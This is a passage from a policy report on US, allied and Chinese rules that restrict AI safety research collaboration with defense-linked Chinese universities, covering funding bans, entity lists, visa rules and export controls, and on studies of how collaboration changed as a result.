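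Some critics would prefer to move the conference out of American jurisdiction. Holding it in Sydney didn't accomplish this, since the foundation is still in California. A foundation in another country would have more freedom, but its American editors and reviewers would not, because OFAC's rules apply to Americans wherever they are. The new organizers would have to keep those Americans from working on papers by SDNs, and might have to follow local sanctions as well.

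CAST objected to more than the breadth of the March rule. Tang quotes CAST as accusing NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". The narrower rule doesn't answer this objection, because an American list still determines who may submit to an international conference. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* adds that the foundation's 2025 board had no member from a mainland Chinese institution. More Chinese board members might have caught the mistake before the rule was published, but they could not have voted to ignore US sanctions.

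Under its handbook, NeurIPS also rejects papers whose "primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", wherever the authors work. Harbin Engineering University's jailbreak defense would pass, but a paper on making missiles deadlier would fail even if it came from a civilian American university. The rule is less useful for dual-use work such as camouflage detection, since authors can usually name a civilian goal.

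## What do US funders, visa rules and universities add?

An American researcher may lose a grant over a project even if it needs no export license and a conference is willing to publish it. Federal agencies can attach conditions to their money that don't apply to researchers in general. The Pentagon, for example, no longer funds university research done jointly with the Seven Sons or NUDT. A 2020 proclamation also keeps many people with ties to those universities from studying or doing research in the United States.

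Most of these conditions depend on who funds the research. A researcher with only private funding is free of nearly all of them, though their university may still object.

### Disclosure under NSPM-33

The disclosure rules come mainly from National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed in January 2021. It instructs agencies that fund research to ask applicants about their outside jobs, appointments and funding, including foreign ones. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also run a research security program.

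NSPM-33 doesn't prohibit work with any foreign institution. But researchers who fail to report required information may lose the grant and the right to apply for others, or face prosecution for a false statement.

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, still relies on its 2022 instructions for carrying out NSPM-33 in its current grant rules. The rules apply to "covered individuals", meaning people who contribute significantly to a project and are essential to it, such as the principal investigator. Most doctoral students don't meet this definition.

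Federal policy also bans participation in certain foreign talent recruitment programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies*. Under a 2022 law, a program can count as "malign" if it has a sponsor in a country such as China, offers pay or another benefit, and requires something improper or restrictive in return, such as hiding the affiliation or recruiting other researchers. A paid visiting post at Beihang could meet this test even if the research were harmless. The Pentagon can't fund a project while a covered individual is in a malign program.

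Screening researchers for ties to China can easily turn into singling out those of Chinese descent. GAO, the congressional watchdog, recommended that five agencies assess whether their procedures reasonably protect against discrimination. NASA and the National Institutes of Health agreed, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) said it would consider the recommendation. The Energy Department disagreed, and the Pentagon did not comment.

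### The section 1286 and 1260H lists

The Pentagon keeps two lists named after sections of the annual defense authorization acts, in which Congress sets defense policy. The Section 1286 list, from the 2019 act, covers foreign research institutions. The Section 1260H list, from the 2021 act, covers Chinese military companies that operate in the United States.

*Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (Hollingsworth, 2026) reports that the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, helped the Pentagon develop the first section 1286 list during Trump's first term. AAU, an association of research universities, explains that Congress used the 2024 act to make the Pentagon notify people it suspects of knowingly working with listed institutions, and to create an appeals procedure. The 2025 act added regular checks on grants and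 a funding ban.

Since fiscal 2026, the Pentagon has not been allowed to fund a university's fundamental research if the research involves an institution on the Section 1286 lists, that institution's employees or its equipment. The current version, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, came out on July 23, 2026, despite the year in the title, and has 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, as MeriTalk reported.

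All of the Seven Sons are on the list, along with NUDT and the PLA's Army Engineering University. Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which had three of the ten leading frontier safety groups that Concordia AI named in 2024, are also on it. Peking University is not, and the only part of Tsinghua on the list is its Center for International Security and Strategy. The list therefore doesn't affect the four leading groups at those two universities.

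The Pentagon's list is an inconsistent guide to military ties. It includes Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, which co-wrote the alignment survey with Beihang, but omits Beijing Jiaotong University, which has PLA contracts. This is partly because the Pentagon lists institutions for activities that make the misuse of American-funded research more likely, rather than for military affiliation.

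A university lawyer could reasonably read the entry for the Chinese Academy of Sciences as covering either the whole academy or only the ten affiliates listed. The entry includes the phrase "and select affiliates", and the ten include the Institute of Computing Technology. The list omits the Institute of Automation in Beijing, which has won PLA contracts for AI.

The section 1260H list matters most to researchers who work with companies. In January 2026 the Pentagon stopped giving fundamental research awards to companies on the list, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. Pentagon-funded researchers also can't use their grants to work with these companies.

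### Pentagon grant reviews

After the Pentagon selects a fundamental research proposal for possible funding, its staff review the covered individuals' talent programs, foreign funding, patents and ties to restricted institutions. They check 13 "Prohibited Entity Lists", including the section 1286 and 1260H lists, the Commerce Department's Entity List and the Treasury's SDN list. The 2025 rules had four, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*.

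Congress imposed the funding ban only for the section 1286 list. The Pentagon extended it to the other 12 as a matter of policy. The ban can be much stricter than the publishers' rules. For example, NeurIPS can publish a paper by a Huawei researcher, but an American university can't use a Pentagon grant to work on it with Huawei.

| What the review finds | Result under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|
| The proposal includes joint research with Beihang | Prohibited |
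| Grant money would go to a listed institution | Prohibited |
| A covered individual is in a malign talent program | Prohibited |
| A covered individual co-wrote a paper with a Beihang professor in the past five years | Mitigation required |
| A covered individual received Chinese funding in the past five years | Mitigation required |
| A covered individual co-wrote a paper with a professor at an unlisted Chinese university | No mitigation, if nothing else raises concern |

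Mitigation means reducing the risk, and officials decide case by case how to do that. They use the lists current on the day of the review, so a four-year-old paper can require mitigation even if the co-author's university was added to a list only last month.

Under the rules, co-authorship should not be a reason to reject a proposal, but an official choosing between two equally good proposals may prefer the one that needs no mitigation plan. The Pentagon can waive the section 1286 ban for a particular grant if an assistant secretary decides that this serves US national security.

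### The House study of Pentagon-funded papers

Much of the recent tightening followed *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It identified about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025, connected to more than 300 grants, that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved Chinese partners. More than 700 of the papers had a partner affiliated with what the committee called China's "defense research and industrial base".

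That category includes the Seven Sons and the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons, but also universities with SASTIND agreements, such as Tsinghua and Peking University. The 700 papers could therefore include work with civilian departments.

The method also reveals little about how the money was used. An acknowledgment shows that a grant supported some part of the work, but not that the Chinese partner received any of the money or that the Pentagon knew about the partnership. The 50% is a share of papers with Chinese partners, and the committee's summary doesn't compare those papers with all Pentagon-funded papers. Many of the partnerships were allowed at the time. The committee complained that the Pentagon often let its researchers work with institutions on the Entity List.

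The committee's individual cases are more worrying than its totals. One American professor, who had worked on Pentagon-funded research for more than a decade, had a 12-year partnership with a Chinese institution. According to a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the partnership helped China develop materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". Institutions tend to exaggerate their achievements, but if the document is accurate, openly published research can help a foreign military a good deal.

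The main cases in the committee's summary concern hypersonics, explosives and advanced materials, so they are weaker evidence about alignment research, even though the committee counted AI as a sensitive field.

The Pentagon's January 2026 memo addressed several of the complaints. It set up a shared collection of risk reviews, which offices had previously kept from one another, and ordered more spot checks after awards. The Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* adds that the Pentagon promised a damage assessment of selected cases. Other complaints remain, including that a researcher who files a patent in China first for a US taxpayer-funded invention still faces mitigation instead of a ban.

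### Bills and proposed rules

The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced the SAFE Research Act along with the study. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with risky institutions under a foreign adversary's control, and Pentagon funding to universities that partner with such institutions. Under the first provision, a researcher who wrote one paper with Beihang could have lost an unrelated NSF grant.

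Section 215 of the 2026 defense act is a much narrower ban. It stops the Pentagon from paying for a joint project with an institution on the section 1286 list, but doesn't cut off the researcher's other funding.

In October 2026, Moolenaar was still asking for a government-wide ban, this time through the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). The bill would prohibit using federal research funds to support collaborations with restricted institutions. As described, it is closer to the Pentagon's current rule than to the SAFE Research Act, because it restricts what the money pays for rather than who can receive it.

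The defense bill for 2027 gives Congress another chance to change the rules. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October, the full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another.

The White House could impose a broader ban without a new law. On May 29, 2026, its budget office, OMB, proposed a rule against using federal grants to collaborate with foreign adversaries and several other groups of countries, according to Zhang (2026). The law firm Dorsey notes that the rule would also cover institutions that these countries own or control, and those affiliated with their militaries. Most Chinese universities are public, so the rule could treat Peking University the same way as Beihang.

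Congress has barred OMB from finalizing its proposed grants rule through December 11, 2026, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule. In mid-November, Congress had not yet decided whether to extend the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026).

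In July, NSF, a major funder of academic computer science, was moving from case-by-case approval to its own full ban on work with restricted institutions and their employees, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). AIBS reports that NSF has removed provisions based only on the OMB proposal from its draft grant guidance. It isn't clear whether this affects the planned ban.

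### The 2020 visa proclamation

The visa rule depends on a person's history, so private funding doesn't change whether it applies. According to Murphy, the May 2020 proclamation covers Chinese citizens who have worked at, studied at or done research for an organization that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy". The strategy is to share technology between the civilian and military sectors. The proclamation suspends entry on the visas that foreign students and visiting scholars normally use, but exempts undergraduates.

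The secretary of state has broad discretion over whom to exclude. There is no official public list of the Chinese organizations covered, but CSET's research suggests that the Seven Sons are probably among them. Someone who graduated from Beihang ten years ago and now studies interpretability at a civilian university could therefore be refused a visa to do a doctorate in the US.

The proclamation has no end date, and no president appears to have revoked it. It is an obstacle to hosting a visitor but doesn't stop researchers from writing a paper together online.

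### How universities decide

When the law permits a project but a funder might object, the university often has to decide whether to go ahead. In 2019, for example, MIT announced an additional review for projects involving China, Russia or Saudi Arabia. Senior administrators considered national security, economic competitiveness and human rights as well as export controls, so a project could be legal and still not get approval.

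A university that followed Murphy's advice to weigh the project, person and field might ask whether all the results of an alignment project will be public and whether the Chinese professor also works in a defense laboratory. The professor's other research matters too. The DeepSeek safety study, for example, had two Beihang authors who had also published on camouflage that misleads image recognition.

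The Pentagon has made this kind of case-by-case judgment harder to defend. On August 17, 2026, it announced that 30 universities had to audit their ties to institutions on the section 1286 list by August 31 (Braverman, Schroeder and Tom, 2026). The Department of War said the universities also had to end "problematic partnerships" to remain eligible for federal research funding.

An unnamed official told Hollingsworth that Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins were among the 30. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon didn't explain how it chose them. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She also worried that the government would hold universities responsible for partnerships that began before the list existed.

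In October the Pentagon announced that all 30 audited universities had dealt with the ties that concerned it. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 actions to end relationships, some with institutions that weren't on the list. Officials praised seven universities for doing more than "minimum compliance".

A compliance officer has little to gain from approving a borderline project. Any benefit goes mostly to the researchers and their field, but if the project attracts attention, the whole university's funding may be at risk. So some universities will probably refuse projects that both the law and the funder allow.

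### A benchmark with Beihang

Suppose an American alignment researcher has a Pentagon grant to study robustness. A group at Beihang invites the researcher to co-author a benchmark that measures how often chatbots mislead users. The collaborators will publish all the prompts, code and results. They need no export license, because the fundamental research exclusion covers the work, and NeurIPS would consider the paper.

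The researcher can't include the benchmark in a new Pentagon proposal without a waiver, because Beihang is on the section 1286 list. It is less clear whether the researcher can add it to the existing grant as a side project. The Pentagon's grant rules define a prohibited collaboration as joint research that the proposal identifies, and the proposal for the existing grant never mentioned Beihang. But the introduction to the section 1286 list describes a ban on funding any fundamental research "that involves collaboration" with a listed institution. A careful university would follow the broader wording.

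The researcher would then have to keep the grant out of the project entirely, so no student whose stipend comes from the grant could work on it, and no experiments could run on computers that the grant paid for. If Pentagon money supported the benchmark, the paper would normally acknowledge it, and anyone repeating the House committee's search could find it.

The Pentagon's rules allow the project if it uses private money. NSF money would be a risky substitute because of the planned ban. Even with private money, the paper would mean that any Pentagon proposal with the researcher as a covered individual would require mitigation for the next five years. The Pentagon doesn't count graduate students as affiliated with their universities, so a paper whose only Beihang author was a doctoral student might not require mitigation, but the student's professor would usually be an author too.

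The researcher should tell the university before starting and ask whether to report any help from Beihang, such as free computing time. The researcher would have to disclose an honorary title from Beihang, even an unpaid one, because it would count as an affiliation. The visa proclamation would probably prevent a Beihang co-author from spending a semester at the American laboratory.

The benchmark looks like a reasonable project to approve under Murphy's criteria, because it tests public chatbots and its results will be public. A university that had just been through a Pentagon audit might still refuse. The American researcher could then wait for Beihang to publish the benchmark and use it independently, probably even with Pentagon money, since downloading a public dataset isn't a collaboration. But Beihang would have designed the benchmark without the researcher's advice.

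## What rules apply outside the United States?

Canada, Japan, Britain, the Netherlands and the European Union also try to keep sensitive research from foreign militaries. Canada and Japan name institutions, Britain and the Netherlands focus on people, and the EU limits who can join the projects it funds. None of the five makes an exception for AI safety research. China also limits what researchers can send abroad. Some scientists, especially in Germany and Japan, object to all military research, including research for their own country.

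### Canada's and Japan's lists

Canada's rule resembles the Pentagon's. Since May 2024, federal agencies have refused to fund a university project if it aims to advance a sensitive technology and anyone working on it has ties to an organization on a government list. A tie means a current job, appointment or research post at the organization, or money or other support from it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023) covers students and research staff as well as the named applicants. Applicants have to declare that they comply, and they can lose the grant and the right to apply for others if the declaration is false.

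Canada's list, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024), originally had 103 organizations, according to the University of Waterloo's *Policy on Sensitive Technology Research & Affiliations of Concern (STRAC)*. All were in China, Russia or Iran, although Canada describes its policy as "country-agnostic". They included the Seven Sons, NUDT, the PLA's Army Engineering University and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. The OpenSanctions database's entry for the list, also titled *Named Research Organizations*, now has 156 entities. The government may have added organizations, or the database may count some more than once.

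None of the ten leading Chinese safety groups that Concordia AI named in 2024 was at an organization on Canada's original list. That list left out Tsinghua, Peking University, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, although the Pentagon's section 1286 list includes the last two. Canada doesn't simply copy American lists. In prepared answers, the Government of Canada (2024) said it left out the Wuhan Institute of Virology because the United States had listed it over "an entirely separate issue".

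Canada's policy doesn't mention alignment research, but it covers most technical work in the field. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision and cybersecurity among its sensitive areas. A project counts if it adds to knowledge that helps develop one of these technologies, but not if it only uses one. A new way to train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests would almost certainly count, while a survey of how teenagers use chatbots would not. An evaluation that runs a set of prompts through existing models is harder to classify, and the government advises researchers to be cautious when they are unsure.

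A Canadian can still write a paper with someone at Beihang. According to the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, co-authorship doesn't make the Canadian "affiliated" with Beihang, and it doesn't affect the Canadian's other grants as long as the Beihang colleague isn't involved in them. But if a grant for sensitive research pays for the paper, including the Beihang co-author could be a breach. The FAQ makes an exception for people who did their share of the work before they moved to a listed university.

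The Canadian policy applies only to current ties, so it is less strict than the Pentagon's grant reviews or the 2020 US visa proclamation. Someone who left Beihang last month can work on a Canadian grant for machine learning research if they have no obligation to go back.

Japan's list applies to exports, not grants. The economy ministry, METI, gives exporters the names of foreign entities that may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction or missiles. The version in METI's *Review of the End User List Providing Information on Foreign Entities* (September 2025) also covers conventional weapons, which makes the list more relevant to AI because a drone that recognizes targets is usually a conventional weapon.

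The Japanese list doesn't ban dealing with the entities on it, but an exporter who does so has to check what the goods or technology are for and may need a license. Japanese export law exempts published technology and basic scientific research, so an openly published alignment paper should normally raise no problem, whoever the co-author is.

### Screening people in Britain and the Netherlands

Under Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign nationals need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can come to Britain for postgraduate study or research in subjects with possible weapons uses. The government extended the scheme in 2021 to cover researchers as well as students. Citizens of EU countries, the United States, Japan and several other allies are exempt.

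Artificial intelligence and computer science are among the subjects the scheme covers, so a Chinese citizen would normally need a certificate to do a doctorate on interpretability in Britain. Officials assess the applicant and the proposed work, so they could approve a Beihang graduate and refuse someone from a university with no known military ties. The scheme doesn't affect a researcher who stays in Beijing and writes a paper with a colleague at Oxford, although British export controls still apply to anything the colleague sends.

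In April 2025, the Dutch government published a draft bill that would similarly require screening before people get access to sensitive knowledge at universities and research institutes. Until such a law takes effect, universities mostly make their own assessments, with advice from a government help desk that opened in 2022. The bill would cover alignment research if the government designated AI broadly as a sensitive field, but might not if it designated only military uses of AI.

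### Horizon Europe

The EU restricts Chinese institutions through Horizon Europe, its main research funding program. The European Commission adopted the program's €14 billion-plus plan for 2026 and 2027 on December 11, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Horizon Europe*. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2026) has one rule for Chinese institutions in general and a stricter one for universities under MIIT, the ministry that supervises the Seven Sons.

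Under the general rule, institutions in China can't join "innovation actions", which are projects closer to producing something usable. They can join ordinary research projects, called "research and innovation actions", only in listed areas such as climate science, biodiversity, food and democracy. These restrictions apply even to unpaid partners and subcontractors, though the Commission can make exceptions case by case.

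Digital technology is not among the open areas. The European Commission's *General Introduction* shows that the program also has separate calls for AI projects under "horizontal activities", but the only open area there is the move to a "nature-positive economy and society". A European alignment project therefore can't normally include Tsinghua. A study of how AI affects elections might be able to include it, because research on democracy and governance is open.

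MIIT universities, including Beihang, can't take part in any project under the plan, whatever its subject. The Commission justifies this with China's military-civil fusion strategy and Horizon Europe's requirement that projects have only civilian uses.

This rule doesn't cover NUDT or the Army Engineering University, because they belong to the PLA. The general rule keeps both out of AI projects, but the plan's text appears to leave them eligible for a project on biodiversity. It is hard to see why a civilian university with defense contracts should face a stricter rule than the military's own universities. In practice, few European scientists are likely to invite NUDT to join a biodiversity project.

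The EU also restricts some institutions outside China. UKRO, an office that advises British universities on EU funding, notes in its *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* that entities in Europe under Chinese control can't join certain innovation actions in critical technologies. But a Chinese citizen working at a Dutch university can take part like any other employee. The European Research Council, which funds individual scientists' projects, has a separate plan that these rules don't cover.

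Science|Business, a news outlet on research policy, reported in November 2025 that the draft would exclude China from half of the program, including health research. Zhong and Hu objected to the exclusion in *Excluding China from 'Horizon Europe' Backfires* (2026), an article in China's official *Science and Technology Daily*.

| Rule | Version | What it restricts | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
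| Canada's research policy | In force since May 2024 | Federal grants for sensitive research | Usually covered, as machine learning |
| Japan's End User List | September 2025 | Exports to listed entities | Not mentioned, but open research is mostly exempt |
| Britain's approval scheme | Extended to researchers in 2021 | Entry for study and research | Covered, as AI or computer science |
| Dutch screening bill | Draft, April 2025 | Access to sensitive knowledge | Depends on the fields designated |
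| Horizon Europe | Plan for 2026–2027 | Participation in EU-funded projects | Not mentioned, but AI projects are mostly closed to Chinese institutions |

### China's draft export controls

China has long had a catalog of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a license. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of which involve AI. Of the 40, 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

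The bans would cover the core technology of large AI models trained on "national key sensitive data", and of AI agents that serve national defense, critical information infrastructure or core government work. A Chinese university that built an agent for the PLA therefore could not share its core technology with a foreign partner, even to study how to make the agent safer. Most universities would probably refuse anyway, because the work would be secret.

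AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the Chinese draft covers running a restricted model on computers abroad, but not using one through a website, app or API. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. Under the Chinese draft, an American safety team could still test a restricted Chinese model over the internet. The team would find it harder to get a copy and study its internals, which interpretability research usually requires.

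Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt. The exemption covers most of the alignment research in English-language journals, including work from the Seven Sons and NUDT. A foreign group can therefore build on NUDT's published training method without permission from anyone in China.

The exemption is less helpful before publication, because an unpublished method is not public technology. A doctoral student at Beihang who emails such a method to a co-author in Singapore may need a license if it falls under one of the restricted entries. An American student in the same position could rely on the fundamental research exclusion.

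The first release of a new model's weights raises a similar problem, because the weights are not public until someone posts them. AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests some releases would still need approval. In July, the Trivium China Podcast had discussed reports that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls on their models. Stricter licensing would hurt safety researchers outside China, because many of them experiment on downloadable Chinese models.

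The ministries took comments on the draft until November 15, but a separate registration rule took effect on the day they announced it. Exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance while the ministries prepare the final catalog. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) cites Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, who said that the registration requirement applies even to exports already under way. Xu added that most controls are not bans.

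China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Officials also called the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The timing makes this a little hard to believe, since the United States and China had both been tightening controls on AI all year.

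### China's other limits

China also lists foreign institutions. On February 24, 2026, its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to 20 Japanese entities that it accused of strengthening Japan's military. Most are companies, but CIRS Group's *China Releases List of Export Controls on Japanese Entities* (2026) also lists the National Defense Academy of Japan, which trains military officers, and Japan's space agency. The ban also applies to people outside China who pass on dual-use items of Chinese origin, much as American rules apply to American goods abroad. The ministry added 20 more entities in June.

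A second Chinese list, a "watch list" of entities whose use of Chinese dual-use items officials said they couldn't verify, includes an ordinary university, the Institute of Science Tokyo. According to MLex's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export-control watch list, Mofcom says* (2026), exporters to these entities need a separate license for each shipment, a risk assessment and a written promise that the items won't strengthen Japan's military. China's commerce ministry has no deadline for deciding on a license, so a robotics laboratory at the institute could wait months for a Chinese part that its competitors in Seoul get in a week.

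Under Chinese secrecy law, people whose jobs give them access to state secrets need official approval to leave the country, and the restrictions continue for a period after they change jobs. This probably affects many of the Seven Sons' weapons scientists, but a chatbot researcher at Beihang with no access to secrets may be free to attend a conference abroad.

Data rules are usually less of an obstacle to alignment research. In March 2024 China's internet regulator waived its export procedures for data from academic cooperation, if the data contain no personal information or "important data", a category that officials define by sector. A benchmark of invented prompts should qualify. Real people's conversations with a chatbot are harder to share because they often contain names, health problems and other personal details. Chinese rules from 2018 also require authors with government funding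 to deposit their data with their own institution before giving them to a foreign journal.

### The KAIST boycott

All the rules so far come from governments worried about foreign militaries. Researchers have also tried to limit military work by universities in friendly countries. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened an AI research center with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. Press reports suggested the center would develop autonomous weapons.

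That April, more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Australia, organized it. The signatories promised not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research projects until its president assured them that the center would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

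KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, denied any intention to develop such weapons and promised that the university would not do research "counter to human dignity". Walsh ended the boycott within a week. The center stayed open, and KAIST kept its partnership with Hanwha.

The boycott's signatories objected to one type of weapon, not to all military research, and KAIST could satisfy them with a public promise. But while the boycott lasted, it was as broad as the Entity List's restrictions, applying to every department at KAIST, including those that had nothing to do with the center. It worked quickly partly because KAIST cared about its standing among foreign scientists and said it had never planned to build such weapons. It would be much harder to get the same promise from a military university such as NUDT.

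### Civilian-use clauses in Germany

Many German universities have a *Zivilklausel*, or civil clause, which commits them to research for peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen adopted one in 1986, and dozens of others followed. The clauses range from general statements of values to bans on accepting military money.

Such a clause excludes different projects than Canada's list does. A German university with a strict clause would turn down a contract from the German military to make a drone's software more reliable, while Canada's policy would allow a Canadian university to accept the same kind of contract from its own military. But the clause would not by itself prevent an open study of chatbot jailbreaks with Beihang, because the study has a civilian purpose. Dual-use work is difficult under either approach, and a clause that depends on the researchers' intentions has little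 effect on how the research is used after publication.

German state governments have weakened civil clauses, which commit universities to civilian research only. North Rhine-Westphalia required its universities to adopt the clauses in 2014 but dropped the requirement in 2019, leaving each university to decide. Bavaria banned them in 2024, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had led many German politicians to see them as an obstacle to defense.

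### The Science Council of Japan

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that it would never take part in research for war. It took a similar position in 1967, after Japanese scientists learned that the US Army had helped pay for an international physics conference in Japan.

In 2017 the council reaffirmed both statements in response to a defense ministry program, started in 2015, that offered grants to universities and companies. The council worried that defense officials would have too much influence over the direction and openness of the research. It asked universities to review such projects on technical and ethical grounds, but it had no power to stop universities from applying.

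The council has since softened its position without withdrawing the 2017 statement. In 2022 its president, Takaaki Kajita, wrote to the government that dual-use research had become difficult to separate from other research. The change makes it easier for Japanese universities to accept defense money for work such as robust image recognition, though they can still refuse under their own rules.

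## Did collaboration fall when the restrictions came in?

Collaboration between Chinese and American scientists peaked in 2019 and has fallen since, including at the Seven Sons. American restrictions probably caused part of the fall, but the trade war and the pandemic came at about the same time. Chinese researchers found other partners, so China's total number of international papers kept growing. None of the studies counts AI safety papers with defense-affiliated co-authors. Their data end in 2025 or earlier, too soon to show the effects of the Pentagon's funding ban or its university audits.

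### A falling share of a growing total

*The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026), a draft for a June 2026 conference, uses the Scopus publication database to study the output of researchers in China. The number of papers with a foreign co-author rose by almost two thirds, even though their share of all papers fell in every field after 2018.

| China's papers | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
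| All papers | 604,000 | 1.31 million | +117% |
| Domestic only | 464,000 | 1.08 million | +133% |
| With a foreign co-author | about 140,000 | about 230,000 | +64% |
| Share with a foreign co-author | 23% | 18% | −5 points |

The share of international papers fell because domestic research grew even faster. Wagner makes the same point but describes international papers as growing at "a very low rate", which doesn't fit totals that imply about 7% a year. Wagner's draft also gives the growth in all papers as 54% instead of 117%. The increase of 706,000 papers is 54% of the 2025 total, so Wagner probably divided by that total instead of the starting year's.

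Wagner found that the share fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, materials science and other fields with military uses, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. One would expect the reverse if restrictions had scared researchers away from sensitive subjects. Wagner's explanation is that restrictions made all collaboration more troublesome, and researchers kept the partnerships that mattered most to their work.

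There are simpler explanations. Wagner notes that China has encouraged more domestic research in the health fields, which would lower their international share even without any American policy. The size of a fall in percentage points also depends on the starting level. A fall from 50% to 40% is 10 points and a fall from 20% to 16% is only 4, but in both cases the share has fallen by a fifth.

Wagner's draft also gives inconsistent dates for the falls by field, 2018 to 2022 in one place and 2018 to 2025 in another. Wagner doesn't claim to have measured the effect of any policy, and points out that partnerships that never formed don't appear in publication data.

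Wagner also compared how computer scientists described their work in titles and abstracts from 2014–2017 and from 2019–2023. In papers with Chinese authors, the word "jamming" became 51% less frequent, although it became much more common worldwide. Wagner suggests that researchers were avoiding language that might attract scrutiny.

The evidence that collaboration fell is mixed. Use of the dual-use terms that Wagner tracked rose by an average of 122% in the Chinese papers, compared with 86% worldwide. "Adversarial", a common word in AI safety, became more than five times as frequent. "Facial recognition" disappeared from the Chinese sample, but "face recognition" declined by about 31%, almost exactly as much as it did worldwide. With only about 9,000 Chinese papers in the sample, a handful of papers could account for some of these changes.

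### Fewer papers with American partners

Wagner's totals combine all foreign countries, so they can't show whether Chinese researchers switched from American partners to European ones. Wagner and Cai (2022), in *Changes in co-publication patterns*, counted American and European partners separately for 2016 to 2021. Papers with American co-authors fell from 12% of China's output to 8%, while the share with co-authors in the European Union and Britain did not fall.

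China's output was growing quickly, so this also overstates the fall in the number of joint papers. A better measure is US–China papers as a share of the world's papers, which fell from 2.71% in 2019 to 2.36% in 2021, a relative fall of 13%. If world output grew, the number of joint papers fell by less than that.

The pandemic is unlikely to be the main cause. The decline began in 2019, before Covid-19 closed borders, and China's work with Europe didn't show a similar drop. Some of the decline may come from how databases count collaborations. They can count a paper as a US–China collaboration if just one author has jobs at both an American and a Chinese university, and Wagner and Cai found fewer authors with posts in both countries. If such an author gives up the Chinese job, perhaps because of the disclosure rules, the count falls even though the same people are still working together.

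ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports the same 2019 peak for technologies that ASPI considers critical. ASPI concludes that the policies of the late 2010s are having an effect, though the United States is still China's largest research partner. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but also with a general worsening of relations that made scientists in both countries more cautious.

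### The Seven Sons before and after listing

*The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Lu and Xiao, 2025) uses records of 361,573 papers by the Seven Sons, a group of universities on the Entity List. The number of papers written with American institutions rose until 2019 and then fell sharply, whether a Chinese or an American author led the work. The number written with other Chinese institutions, and with partners in countries such as France and Russia, kept rising through 2023.

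The growth with other countries is good evidence that the Seven Sons didn't simply become less interested in foreign partners, but weaker evidence that the Entity List caused the fall. Lu and Xiao date the listing of the two Harbin universities to May 2019, but Harbin Engineering University was added in June 2020, according to *From Innovation to Weaponization*, a report by Strider, a company that sells security intelligence. The decline therefore began before that listing. Papers also take months or years to write and publish, so many of those published in 2020 resulted from earlier decisions.

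The Entity List doesn't forbid writing papers together, so any effect on open research would come mainly from caution. One could measure that effect by comparing the Seven Sons with similar Chinese universities that the United States hadn't listed. If American co-authorship fell equally in both groups, the listing probably made little difference. Lu and Xiao don't make this comparison, and they describe their study as preliminary.

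Some of Lu and Xiao's numbers also look wrong. They appear to count 203,112 papers that the Seven Sons led with American partners, which would be more than 80% of all the papers the seven universities led. Strider counts fewer than 20,000 for the Seven Sons since 2017. Lu and Xiao find no papers with American partners before 2007, more likely because address data is missing than because there was no collaboration.

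### Isolating the effect of American policy

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) has a much stronger design. It examines the effects of the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against Chinese economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to early 2022. In many of the cases, prosecutors accused researchers with federal grants of failing to disclose Chinese jobs or income, rather than of spying.

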